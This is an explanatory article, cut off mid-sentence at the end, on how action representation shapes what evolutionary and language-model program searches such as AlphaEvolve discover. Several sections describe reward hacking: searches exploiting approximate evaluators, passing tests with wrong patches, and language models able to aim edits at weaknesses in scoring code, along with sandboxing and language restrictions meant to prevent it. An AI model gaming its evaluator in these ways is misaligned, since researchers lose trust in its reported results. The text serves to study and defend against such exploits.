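# How action representation shapes what open-ended AI search discovers and exploits

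## How a search turns written candidates into scored behaviour

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods that work roughly like animal breeding. The computer keeps a stock of candidate solutions, copies some of them with small changes, tests the copies, and copies those that test well more often. Early users designed airfoils and steam nozzles this way. More recently, researchers have used large language models to make the changes, and the candidates have become whole computer programs. This version, called program search, has produced new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms.

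*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) explains that evolution can happen in any medium with replication, variation and selection. In a computer, replication means copying a data structure, and variation means altering the copy, often at random. Selection usually relies on a fitness function, which is code that scores results according to the researcher's preferences. For a walking robot, it might measure how far the robot walks before falling.

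The search edits a written candidate, but the researcher cares about what the candidate does. In terms borrowed from biology, the genotype is the candidate as written, such as a bit string, a list of numbers or a program. The phenotype is the behaviour or object that results when an interpreter runs or decodes the genotype. The interpreter may be a simulator, a language runtime such as Python's, or a physical chip. An evaluator then scores the phenotype, and a variation operator makes new candidates from old ones.

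Researchers define "representation" differently. *An analysis of the locality of binary representations* reserves the term for the function that maps genotypes to phenotypes. Ashlock, McGuinness and Ashlock (2012), in *Representation in Evolutionary Computation*, use it for the data structure together with the variation operators that act on it. Their broader sense is more useful for studying search, because changing the operators changes the search problem even when the strings stay the same. They call it a logical error to speak of *the* fitness landscape of a problem. The data structure supplies the points and the operators determine which points are neighbours, so a problem has no landscape until someone chooses a representation.

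### A robot with three instructions

Ashlock and colleagues illustrate this with walks on a grid, and a miniature version is small enough to work out completely. A robot starts in the lower-left square of a two-by-two grid. Its program is three letters, each U, D, L or R for up, down, left or right. If a move would take the robot through a wall, it stays where it is. The score is the number of different squares it has stood on, including the starting square, so the best possible score is 4.

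Suppose a cycle of the search begins with one program in the stock, U R U, which scores 3. The search copies it, and the variation operator replaces one letter at random, say the last U with a D. The interpreter, a few lines of simulator code, moves the robot up, right and down. The evaluator counts four squares, so U R D joins the stock with a score of 4, and selection favours it over its parent in the next round.

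| Program | What the robot does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| U R U | up, right, bumps into the top wall | 3 |
| U R D | up, right, down | 4 |
| U R R | up, right, bumps into the right-hand wall | 3 |
| U U U | up, bumps into the top wall twice | 2 |

The random change could have produced any of the nine single-letter variants of U R U. One scores 4, five still score 3, and three drop to 2. The change to U R R is a neutral mutation because the genotype is different but the robot takes the same route.

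Real searches keep many candidates, either as a population that turns over or as an archive that only grows. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero. A mediocre agent can therefore become the ancestor of a very good one much later. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The full system also beat a variant that always built on the latest agent.

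Zhang and colleagues call their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, open-ended. An open-ended search keeps producing new kinds of candidate instead of stopping at one fixed target, as the robot search could at 4. The purest cases that Lehman and colleagues describe have no explicit fitness function, and digital organisms compete for memory and processor time. The Darwin Gödel Machine still ranks its agents on a benchmark, so open-endedness is better treated as a matter of degree.

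An action language is the set of commands or programs that a searching system can issue. The robot's language has four commands. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had only two tools, one for editing files and one for running commands in Bash, the standard command line on Linux machines. The number of commands is a poor measure of how much a language allows, because a single Bash command can start almost any program on the computer.

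### A language model as the variation operator

Swapping letters at random works for a three-letter program, but in a few hundred lines of Python, most random swaps would only produce a syntax error. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) has language models make the changes instead.

The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and uses special comments to mark the blocks of code that the system may rewrite. The system then repeats a loop. A controller draws a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background from the user. The model replies with edits, each giving an exact passage to find and its replacement. The controller applies the edits to make a child program, the evaluator runs and scores it, and the child goes into the database. To keep the programs varied,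 the database's design is based on two older techniques, separate "islands" of candidates and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds.

A Google Cloud tutorial uses the loop to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The starting program arranges the circles in rings. Gemini, Google's language model, rewrites the arranging code, and the evaluator adds up the radii. If circles overlap or extend outside the square, the evaluator returns a score of minus infinity and a short note on what went wrong, which is added to later prompts.

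The robot's random letter swaps use no information about the evaluator, but a language model can aim its changes because it is given the task description, earlier scores and error messages. It could equally aim them at a weakness in the scoring code, which is a good reason for the advice in Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* to keep the scoring logic in a separate file that the model does not see.

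AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, then tried it on 67 mathematical problems, where it matched the best known results on most and improved on several. According to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026), any Google Cloud customer can now use the system, with the evaluator running on the customer's own machines. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists Gemini 4 Argon as the default model for experiments created since 26 October 2026. The loop has the same outline as in 2025, but its variation operator is now a much newer model.

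### What a representation fixes

A representation determines which candidates a search can write, which it can reach with one change, and which it is likely to try. The size of the search space is a bad guide to these three things, although people often use the phrase to cover all of them.

The action representation determines which programs a search can write. Ashlock and colleagues gave their robot a 4 × 4 grid and fifteen moves. With the letters U, D, L and R, there are 4¹⁵ possible programs, about a billion. They also tried a relative code with three instructions: go forward, turn right and go forward, and turn left and go forward. This code allows 3¹⁵ programs, about 14 million. It cannot express a step straight back to the previous square, which always wastes a move, but it can express all 52 perfect walks. The search usually finished sooner with the relative code, but on a 5 × 5 grid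 that code did worse than the four-letter one.

How far one change can move a program depends on the operator. In the miniature robot world, U D R scores 3, and no single replacement can bring it to 4, because both perfect programs (U R D and R U L) differ from it in at least two letters. If the operator can insert a letter and the robot obeys only the first three, adding an R after the U makes the program begin U R D. The set of three-letter programs is the same as before, but U D R is now one change away from the best score.

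Ashlock and colleagues built this kind of reach into a third code. It uses strings of 30 letters, and the robot ignores lower-case ones, so changing a letter's case inserts or deletes a move. There are about 10²⁷ possible strings, and billions of them produce the same walk. Searching this space gave the best average on the 4 × 4 grid and was clearly the best on the 5 × 5.

Of the 64 three-letter programs, eight leave the robot standing still and only two make it visit every square, each by a different route. Phenotype frequency is the share of all genotypes that produce a given phenotype, so it is 1 in 8 for standing still and 1 in 64 for each perfect tour. A search that writes programs at random will therefore, on average, produce a robot that stands still eight times as often as it produces either tour.

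With program search, the odds also depend on what the programs describe. Novikov and colleagues note that a user can have AlphaEvolve evolve a solution directly, a function that constructs it, or a program that searches for it. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate the appeal of searching among programs with graphs, which are networks of points and links. A short program can often generate a highly regular graph, while the many messy graphs where an ordinary search gets stuck may have no simple program. They suggest that searching among programs therefore favours simple, structured answers. This is a plausible account of why the method works, though they offer it as a possibility, not a measured effect.

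A search also depends on which edits its language model tends to write. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-type systems, using five models, and had another model label every edit. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common kind of edit but not the most useful. Changes to a program's architecture had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score, a figure based on more than a thousand edits. Edits that brought in an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds, but that figure is shaky because it rests on 104 edits and on the one label that fared badly in a check against human annotators. In the typical run, about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. Although the models were writing in Python or C++, general-purpose languages that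 allow almost anything, they used much of the budget on small adjustments and on code they had already thrown away.

### Limits on language and limits on access

An exploit, also called specification gaming or reward hacking, is a candidate that scores well without doing the intended task. In a well-known example, the automatic program-repair system GenProg changed a faulty sorting program to return an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted. Georgiev and colleagues also saw exploits in some problems that required a function to be positive everywhere. The evaluator checked this only approximately, at separate points, and AlphaEvolve found ways to exploit the approximation.

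Designers can respond with a language restriction, which limits the commands a candidate may contain, regardless of what those commands would affect. For example, Google Cloud recommends that AlphaEvolve users parse a candidate's code before running it and reject the candidate if it contains any Python feature on a prohibited list. The list includes `os`, which gives access to the operating system, and `eval`, which runs text as code.

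An access restriction limits which files, processes or devices a command can use, whatever language it is written in. For example, each candidate can be run in a container, a sealed-off environment on the computer, with no network connection and no copy of the test answers. The candidate may then contain any command for opening files, but none of them can reach the answers. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* makes AlphaEvolve's users responsible for the evaluator's security and access controls.

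Marked blocks limit which code the model can edit, but not what that code can do when it runs. The Google Cloud tutorial presents them as the feature that stops the search from gaming the score, because the model cannot rewrite the scoring code. However, Google Cloud's own list of risks includes leaked test data and floating-point edge cases that inflate a score. A running candidate may also be able to open a scoring file that is hidden from the model, unless the system's permissions prevent it.

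The choice of language may not be enough to prevent exploits, as the robot example shows. If the programmer forgets to put walls in the simulator, the program U U U moves the robot up one real square and then off the floor, through two squares that should not exist, for a perfect score of 4. Of the 64 programs, 36 now score 4, and 34 of those are exploits. None of the programs can open a file or call the operating system, so there is no suspicious command to ban or access to remove.

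Switching to the relative code raises the share of exploits among all the programs the search can write from 53% to 93%. The relative code has only 27 programs, and every one scores 4 because none can step straight back, but only two do the task. Someone might have chosen this code precisely because it leaves out useless moves.

The example is a toy with a planted bug, so it doesn't show that restrictions never help. If cheating requires reading an answer file and the language offers no way to read files, that exploit is gone. But the interpreter and the evaluator still process every remaining command, and either may contain mistakes that ordinary commands can reach. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve needed many months to discover the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions, which suggests how hard it is to state a task completely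 in advance. It is unclear whether a restricted action language removes exploits or mostly moves them into the code that runs and scores the commands it still permits.

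## What a representation allows a search to express

A search can only return answers that its representation can express, so the representation limits how good the results can be. A richer representation may not help much if the search stalls far below that limit, and a better algorithm won't help when every search algorithm already reaches it.

### Three ways to write a graph

Georgiev and colleagues explain how AlphaEvolve works using the problem of finding a graph with 50 points, as many links as possible, and no closed loop of three or four links. The obvious representation is a list of links. The 50 points form 1,225 pairs, so each candidate is a set of 1,225 yes-or-no choices, and the search adds or removes one link at a time.

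AlphaEvolve can instead evolve a program that builds the graph. This favours regular graphs. It also gives the search more ways to succeed, because many different programs can build the same best graph. However, calling a language model takes much longer than changing a link, so the search may try thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for the graph. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best graph it finds. One slow model call can therefore lead to a search through millions of graphs. New programs start from the best graph so far, so broad exploration tends to work well early on and fine adjustment later. Georgiev and colleagues got much better results this way than by asking for the construction directly. However, the evolved programs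 are hard to interpret, and several of them may have contributed in succession to the final graph.

All three forms can describe any graph of a given size. For example, a list of links can describe any graph on 50 points, and a program can contain that list. But the choice of form affects which graphs the search is likely to reach.

The ceiling does change if the mathematician wants a rule for every size, because a list of links for 50 points doesn't describe any graph on 51. For such problems AlphaEvolve has a generalizer mode, in which it writes a program that takes the size n as input. The evaluator then scores the program on many values of n. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to look for small Kakeya sets, sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in spaces whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found a construction with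 at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, a slight improvement on the best earlier result. A general construction also gave them a general statement to prove, which a list of points for a single prime would not have done. For one of the Kakeya constructions, Google's Deep Think system derived a proof and a formula for the size, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

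A search can also stop well short of what its representation allows. One test problem, the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, has a known best constant of about 1.5675, and some lists of numbers come arbitrarily close to it. Search mode reached 1.5080. Generalizer mode quickly found a simple pattern that gives 1.5, then reached about 1.533 after the researchers gave it hints from a published construction.

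### Changing the formulation of a problem

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked how much the search algorithm matters when everything around it stays the same. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple baselines on nine mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. All three methods used models from the Gemini 2.5 family, and each had a budget of $20 of model calls per problem.

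One baseline repeatedly sampled programs from the model and kept the best. The other worked in batches, with each prompt showing the model three randomly chosen programs that had run without errors in the previous batch. Neither made better programs more likely to be shown to the model. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so a win on any single problem is weak evidence, but the more complicated system had no clear overall advantage.

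On one problem, the uncertainty inequality, every method got the same answer. The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Each of the two is never negative beyond a certain distance from zero, and the product of these distances can't fall below some constant C, whose exact value is unknown. Any suitable function gives an upper limit on C, so the goal is to find one that makes the product small.

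No computer can try every function. The evaluator therefore accepted only functions of this form, where the H terms are standard polynomials called Hermite polynomials and the search chooses the four weights α:

f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] · e^(−πx²), with z = √(2π) · x

Mathematicians had already used this form to get a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved it only to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large. The rescaling made the search easier, but only the extra terms gave it new functions to search. Setting the four extra weights to zero recovers every four-term function, so the best achievable bound could not get worse.

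The new bound was not a record. Georgiev and colleagues got bounds that were even lower by using a different family of polynomials and having AlphaEvolve specify the function's double roots, where it touches zero without crossing it.

| What the search chooses | Best upper bound on C |
|---|---|
| Weights of four Hermite terms | 0.3521 |
| Weights of eight Hermite terms | 0.3482 |
| Six double roots | 0.3283 |
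| Twelve double roots | 0.3216 |

The best bound they cite is 0.3102, from unpublished work by Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves. The function behind it seems to have a different character, and they suspect AlphaEvolve would need yet another formulation to find it.

A richer formulation is also harder to evaluate accurately. Gideoni and colleagues stopped at eight terms because higher-order polynomials caused numerical instability. For this problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a slower evaluator that used exact fractions and a fast floating-point one that they describe as less accurate, or "leaky".

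Gideoni and colleagues also tested a smaller search space. When they capped each circle's radius at 0.1 in the problem of packing 26 circles, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines stopped at a total radius of 2.514, compared with about 2.636 normally. The cap was bound to lower the score, since good packings contain circles with a radius of about 0.13, but the agreement between three quite different methods is more informative.

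Differences in results don't always come from what a representation can express. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal, non-overlapping spheres that all touch a central one, while the baselines found 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. All of these systems could have expressed the 593-sphere arrangement. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert help, so its search algorithm may not explain the gap.

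Systems like ShinkaEvolve write programs in Python, which can express any computation. On the uncertainty inequality, though, every program had to output the weights for four terms. Gideoni and colleagues call this a "confined" form of open-endedness. The system can keep producing new programs, but it can't change the formulation, and changing the formulation mattered most on this problem.

Some systems search over formulations of a problem. *FormuEvo* (2026) describes one for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. The same problem can often be written with different sets of constraints, and a standard solver may solve some versions much faster than others. FormuEvo uses language models to rewrite the constraints and keeps the formulations that score best. A person still supplies the problem description and a starting template.

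### Search algorithms at equal cost

Later comparisons mostly support the view that elaborate search algorithms add little. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, giving every procedure the same number of model outputs within each combination. No procedure was reliably best, and variants of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, generally ranked below simpler procedures.

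Search methods that produce the same number of candidates can use very different numbers of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per candidate because its prompts contain earlier programs. Writing a program from scratch used 4,000 to 6,000.

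They then gave both approaches the same number of tokens and removed programs that had gamed the scoring code. Evolution was ahead by at most 5% in 12 of 15 pairings of method and task, and by 23% to 28% in the other three. Those three all involved the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had largely levelled off, so a larger budget might have widened the gaps.

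The number of runs can also change how search systems rank. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on a task about planning data broadcasts. EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each had forty.

Keeping something from earlier attempts seems worthwhile. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) had a model repeatedly edit the best program found so far, without keeping an archive or trying to preserve variety. For the same number of outputs, this method beat repeatedly editing the original program on two mathematical problems and tied with it on a third.

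The best evidence that search strategy still matters is *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), which let a coding agent decide which earlier programs to study, what experiments to run and when to change course. On eleven mathematical and systems tasks, the agent matched or beat every baseline that used the same model. On a code-optimisation task, it produced faster code than the other frameworks did with the same budget and model (Claude Opus 5). The choice of search strategy may therefore matter more as models improve, if the models can make that choice themselves. The evaluator stayed fixed, so even this agent could not change what counted as an answer.

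At equal cost, a more elaborate search often gains only a few per cent, though it gains more on tasks such as Heilbronn, where further editing improves a good program. The evidence that formulation matters more than the search algorithm is limited. It depends heavily on one problem that Gideoni and colleagues already knew how to improve, and none of these studies compares many formulations with many algorithms at the same cost.

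### A small language against free Python

Giving a search more to write with can also make its programs harder to evolve. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, studied this with ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash write programs in a domain-specific language, a small vocabulary made for one kind of problem. The language had 91 functions, based on 1,000 training puzzles and built without looking at the 120 test puzzles. For comparison, they also had the model write unrestricted Python.

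Plain sampling submitted the one or two programs that best reproduced the worked examples. The evolutionary version started with the same programs, then altered and recombined them without calling the model again. The table gives the average number of puzzles solved out of 120.

| Programs from the model | Method | Small language | Free Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Sampling | 41.8 | 45.4 |
| One | Sampling, then evolution | 51.7 | 53.0 |
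| Two | Sampling | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Two | Sampling, then evolution | 58.4 | 60.3 |

Under plain sampling, free Python won all 15 comparisons across all budgets, by 1.7 to 12.2 puzzles. With two starting programs, evolution cut free Python's lead from 5.0 puzzles to 1.9, about as much as the results varied between repeats. Correcting for crashes in numerical libraries, which affected free Python more, raises the lead to 3.0. At the largest budgets, the winner changed from one repeat to the next.

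Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to types. A function's type specifies the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. In their language, `holes` takes a grid and returns a list of shapes, `recolor` changes the colour of a shape, and `paste_all` draws a list of shapes onto a grid. Together they make a program that fills every hole with a chosen colour. The search can replace `holes` with any other expression that returns a list of shapes, and the program will usually still run.

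In free Python, finding the holes might take a dozen lines that depend on a variable defined earlier or on an array of a particular size. If the search moves those lines into another program, they will often fail. But language models have been trained on a lot of ordinary Python and none of this new language, which probably explains why free Python did better before evolution. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test the effect of types separately, which it could have done by removing them and keeping the same 91 functions.

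The small language was usually rich enough to fit the examples. The researchers also had the model write the answer grid directly, without a program. This solved 93 puzzles, counting only those where every test grid was correct, compared with 68 for the best program method. On 28 puzzles only the direct answers succeeded, and for 27 of those the search had found a program that reproduced every worked example but failed on the new grid. The language may still have been unable to express the intended rule, but the results show that a program isn't always the best thing to ask for, especially when the answer is small enough for a model to write out in full.

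Free Python had a clearer advantage in another experiment from the same study. Quantum computers need decoders, programs that infer from noisy measurements how to correct errors. When the researchers limited AlphaEvolve to 38 operations based on published decoders, its best program failed 4.26% of the time and took 53 milliseconds per case. In free Python, it wrote an exact solver that failed only 1.95% of the time but took 168 milliseconds. A different search found a better program with the same 38 operations, which failed 3.17% of the time and took 36 milliseconds.

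### When small edits have small effects

Recombination works only if some useful behaviour survives the edit. A representation has high locality if small changes to the genotype cause small changes in the phenotype.

Suppose, for example, that a search stores a whole number from 0 to 63 as six bits and can flip one bit at a time. In ordinary binary, 31 is 011111 and 32 is 100000, so moving from 31 to 32 takes six flips. *The search for spinning black hole binaries in mock LISA data* (2010) describes this obstacle in a search for signals in simulated gravitational-wave data. Gray code uses the same 64 strings but assigns them so that neighbouring numbers differ by one bit.

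| Encoding | 31 | 32 | Numbers one flip away from 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary | 011111 | 100000 | 15, 23, 27, 29, 30, 63 |
| Gray code | 010000 | 110000 | 0, 16, 24, 28, 30, 32 |

Binary and Gray code can represent the same numbers, so the best available answer is the same in both. But suppose that answer is 32, the score falls steadily with distance from it, and a search that flips one bit at a time has reached 31. In binary, every flip makes the score worse, while in Gray code one flip reaches 32.

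Gray code guarantees that a small change in the number needs only a small change in the string, but a single flip can still take 31 to 0. Averaged over all 64 numbers, a random flip changes the value by 10.5 in both Gray code and ordinary binary. *A condition for the genotype-phenotype mapping* measures how often small changes correspond in each direction for ordinary binary. A small mutation produced a small change in the value about 51% of the time, while a small change in the value came from a small mutation about 62% of the time.

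Researchers still disagree about how much locality helps. *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026) summarises the debate. Rothlauf argued that a representation needs high locality to keep easy problems easy, and Whitley gave a theoretical case for Gray code on realistic problems. Shastri and Frachtenberg later questioned whether locality explains the difference between Gray code and ordinary binary. The paper treats the question as open but considers high locality the more reliable choice on average. The black-hole search alternated between Gray code and binary, and added a mutation that shifts the encoded number directly by a small amount.

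Locality is harder to define for programs because, as *DeltaEvolve* (2026) points out, the space of programs has no natural measure of closeness. Changing `<` to `>` can reverse what a program does, while renaming all its variables has no effect. In search mode, a small change to the search procedure may also lead it to a completely different graph.

### What the model sees

*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) points out that even in Python, the language model restricts the search to a learned subset of plausible programs. Which programs the search can reach in practice therefore depends partly on the prompt.

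Georgiev and colleagues found that a single hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's search for small Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets. They worked in a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime. Without the hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is many more when q is large. AlphaEvolve soon found sets with savings of that order and eventually reached the stated size. The researchers had not told it how to construct such a set or given it a larger language.

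In other experiments, they wanted a program that worked for every n. The programs AlphaEvolve wrote generalised better when they showed it its earlier best solutions only for small n than when they gave it more data. They think having fewer examples encourages more fundamental ideas. This makes sense, since a program can treat many known answers as separate cases but has little to copy from a few small ones. However, they report this as an observation from several problems, without a measured comparison.

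Showing fewer examples is safe only if the evaluator tests the program on others. In generalizer mode, the evaluator scored programs on many values of n. The search on ARC puzzles could check programs only against the worked examples. It found programs that reproduced all of these examples for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but it failed to solve at least 38 of those 106.

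## Why a search finds common behaviours before better ones

Most representations encode some behaviours with far more genotypes than others, and random changes tend to produce those common behaviours first. A search may therefore never generate an excellent solution that its representation allows. The same goes for exploits, which can't spread until the search has generated one.

### How long a behaviour takes to appear

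If N_p of the N_G possible genotypes produce a phenotype p, its frequency is

F_p = N_p / N_G

Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022), in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, estimated these frequencies for a very small programming language. Its programs have three inputs and one output, each TRUE or FALSE, and six instructions that use the operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR. There are 200 possible instructions, so there are 200⁶ (6.4 × 10¹³) programs, but only 256 possible functions. Hu and colleagues generated a billion programs at random and counted how many computed each function.

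| Function | Programs in a random billion |
|---|---|
| Always FALSE | about 109 million |
| Easy target | 46 million |
| Medium target | 3,130 |
| Hard target | 772 |

Seventeen of the 256 functions never appeared. "Always FALSE" was about 140,000 times as common as the hard target, partly because there are so many ways to write it. For example, any program that never writes to its output register returns FALSE, whatever else it does. In general, fewer programs computed the functions that need more instructions, and Hu and colleagues found that those functions were also harder for an evolutionary search to discover.

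Suppose a search makes M new mutants in each generation, and each one is like a random draw from all the genotypes. On average, M × F_p of them will have phenotype p, so the average wait is about

1 / (M × F_p) generations.

With 1,000 mutants per generation, a behaviour found in 1 in 10,000 mutants takes about 10 generations to appear on average, and one found in 1 in 10 million takes about 10,000. The wait varies a lot from run to run. Half of all runs would find the common behaviour within about 7 generations and the rare one within about 6,900.

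The score doesn't appear in this formula. Selection can favour a good behaviour only after a mutation has produced it.

### When a fitter rival arrives too late

Mutants are altered copies of whatever the population contains at the moment, so they aren't really random draws from the whole space. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, therefore replaced F_p with a local frequency, φ_pq. This is the chance that one random mutation turns a genotype with phenotype q into one with phenotype p, averaged over all the genotypes for q. If a population has N individuals, each genotype has L letters, and each letter mutates with probability μ, the median wait for p is

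T_p ≈ ln 2 / (N × L × μ × φ_pq) generations.

The formula works when mutations are plentiful. When they are rare, a large population tends to share a single genotype, and adding individuals mostly produces the same mutants again. The wait is then longer than the formula predicts, but it is still inversely proportional to φ_pq.

Schaper and Louis first tested this on an artificial map that assigned 16.8 million genotypes at random to 58 phenotypes. Each phenotype's local frequency was almost the same as its global frequency, and the theory predicted well how long each phenotype took to appear.

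Schaper and Louis then used RNA, a molecule whose strand folds on itself. The genotype was a sequence of 20 letters, and the phenotype was the shape that standard software predicted it would fold into. About 1.1 trillion sequences fold into 11,219 shapes. A population of 100 started on one of the most common shapes, and the easiest new shapes to find appeared after about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced had still not appeared. They estimate that finding them all would take more than 10¹³ generations.

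Global frequency only roughly predicted these waiting times. About 2,600 of the other shapes, including some that were quite common overall, were more than one mutation away from the starting shape. Even shapes with very similar local frequencies had waiting times that differed about tenfold. But the frequencies varied so widely that the common shapes still appeared well before the rare ones.

Schaper and Louis tested whether higher fitness could make up for rarity, using two shapes of 12-letter RNA that were both fitter than the shape the population started with. A mutation produced the common shape with probability 0.067 and the rare one with probability 0.0015, about 45 times less often. Populations of 1,000 were much more likely to end up with the common shape, even when the rare one was much fitter. No single mutation could turn one shape into the other, so a population that had settled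 on the common shape was on a separate, lower fitness peak.

The common shape won partly because it kept reappearing. It was only 0.2% fitter than the starting shape, and a mutant with such a small advantage usually dies out by chance, so each reappearance gave it another chance to spread. Reappearing matters less in program search, which usually keeps a clearly better candidate as soon as it finds one, but a rare program is still less likely to be found.

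Common behaviours can still be good ones. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026), a review of the biological evidence, describes a strong bias towards a few phenotypes as a shared property of maps from genotype to phenotype. It also cites Greenbury and colleagues, who assigned fitness at random in three realistic maps and found that the maps' shared properties made the fittest phenotype easier to reach. In another study, researchers used random RNA sequences to accurately predict the properties of natural non-coding RNA, which suggests that common shapes are often fit enough. But populations may not reach the best phenotype even when a route to it exists. In Biomorphs, a model of developing two-dimensional shapes, such routes often existed but very few populations reached the target.

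### Robots that spun towards the light

Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) evolved controllers in eight real robots, each with two wheels and two light sensors. The task was to reach a lamp in the middle of a pen. The controller's only input was which sensor was receiving more light. It used four whole numbers from −8 to 7 to convert this input into two wheel speeds, so there were 16⁴, or 65,536, possible controllers. The more often a robot reached the lamp, the more often it broadcast its numbers, with small random changes, and nearby robots could copy them.

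In the classical solution, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, the robot curves toward whichever side the light is on. In many runs, however, the robots learned to spin, always turning in the same direction and tightening or loosening the curve according to the light. Lehman and colleagues report that later analysis found spinning to fill an extremely large part of the genetic space. The classical solution fills only a tiny part because it needs a delicate balance of small turns.

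The original paper was more cautious, listing abundance as one of several possible explanations. The controller's arithmetic gives the later account some support. About 70% of the 65,536 settings turn the robot the same way whichever sensor is brighter. About 20% turn it in opposite directions, and half of those steer a forward-moving robot away from the lamp. But many settings of both kinds never reach the lamp, so these figures don't give the ratio of working spinners to working classical controllers.

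Spinning was also a good solution. The robots read their sensors infrequently, so a robot using the classical method would miss the lamp if it drove too fast, while a spinning robot could use higher speeds. Spinning was also less affected by hardware differences between robots and less likely to get them stuck in corners. The evolved robots reached the lamp at least as often as robots with the best hand-tuned classical controller. Abundance and selection probably both favoured spinning, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

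### Whether the exploit or the honest solution comes first

The same reasoning applies to exploits. If each candidate is an independent draw, with probability a of being an exploit and probability b of being an honest solution, the exploit comes first with probability

a / (a + b).

An exploit that is a hundred times as common as the honest solution will come first about 99% of the time.

Simple exploits may often have this advantage. Suppose a program in the language that Hu and colleagues studied must return TRUE only when all three inputs are TRUE. A program that always returns FALSE is right for seven of the eight possible input combinations. If the evaluator did not test the eighth, this program would get a perfect score, and a random search would produce such a program about once every nine attempts.

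Some data on this comes from automatic program repair, where a search changes faulty software until it passes a set of tests. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 defects in eight open-source projects. They looked for correct patches, which fix the defect, and for wrong patches that still pass every test. Such a wrong patch is an exploit, even if it doesn't look devious.

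For 45 of the defects, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. For most of the others, each space contained at most one. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. For the programming language PHP, whose test suite had at least ten times as many tests as any other project's, such patches outnumbered correct ones only by tens to one. Better tests reduced the number of exploits without changing what the search could write.

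At odds of several hundred to one, a system that tried patches in random order would find a correct one first less than 1% of the time. SPR and Prophet did far better because they ranked the patches, SPR with hand-written rules and Prophet with features learned from successful human patches. The basic search space contained correct patches for 19 defects. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of these with SPR and 15 with Prophet.

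Long and Rinard also tried richer search spaces, which contained correct patches for up to 24 defects, but the two systems often found fewer correct patches in them. The systems had more candidates to test in the same 12 hours, and a wrong patch was more likely to pass the tests before they reached the correct one. A more expressive representation can therefore make a better result possible while also making the search more likely to find an exploit first.

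If the exploit is rarer than the honest solution, a short search will probably miss it. But this protection doesn't last. If each candidate has probability q of being an exploit, all n candidates avoid it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For an exploit with a frequency of 1 in 100,000:

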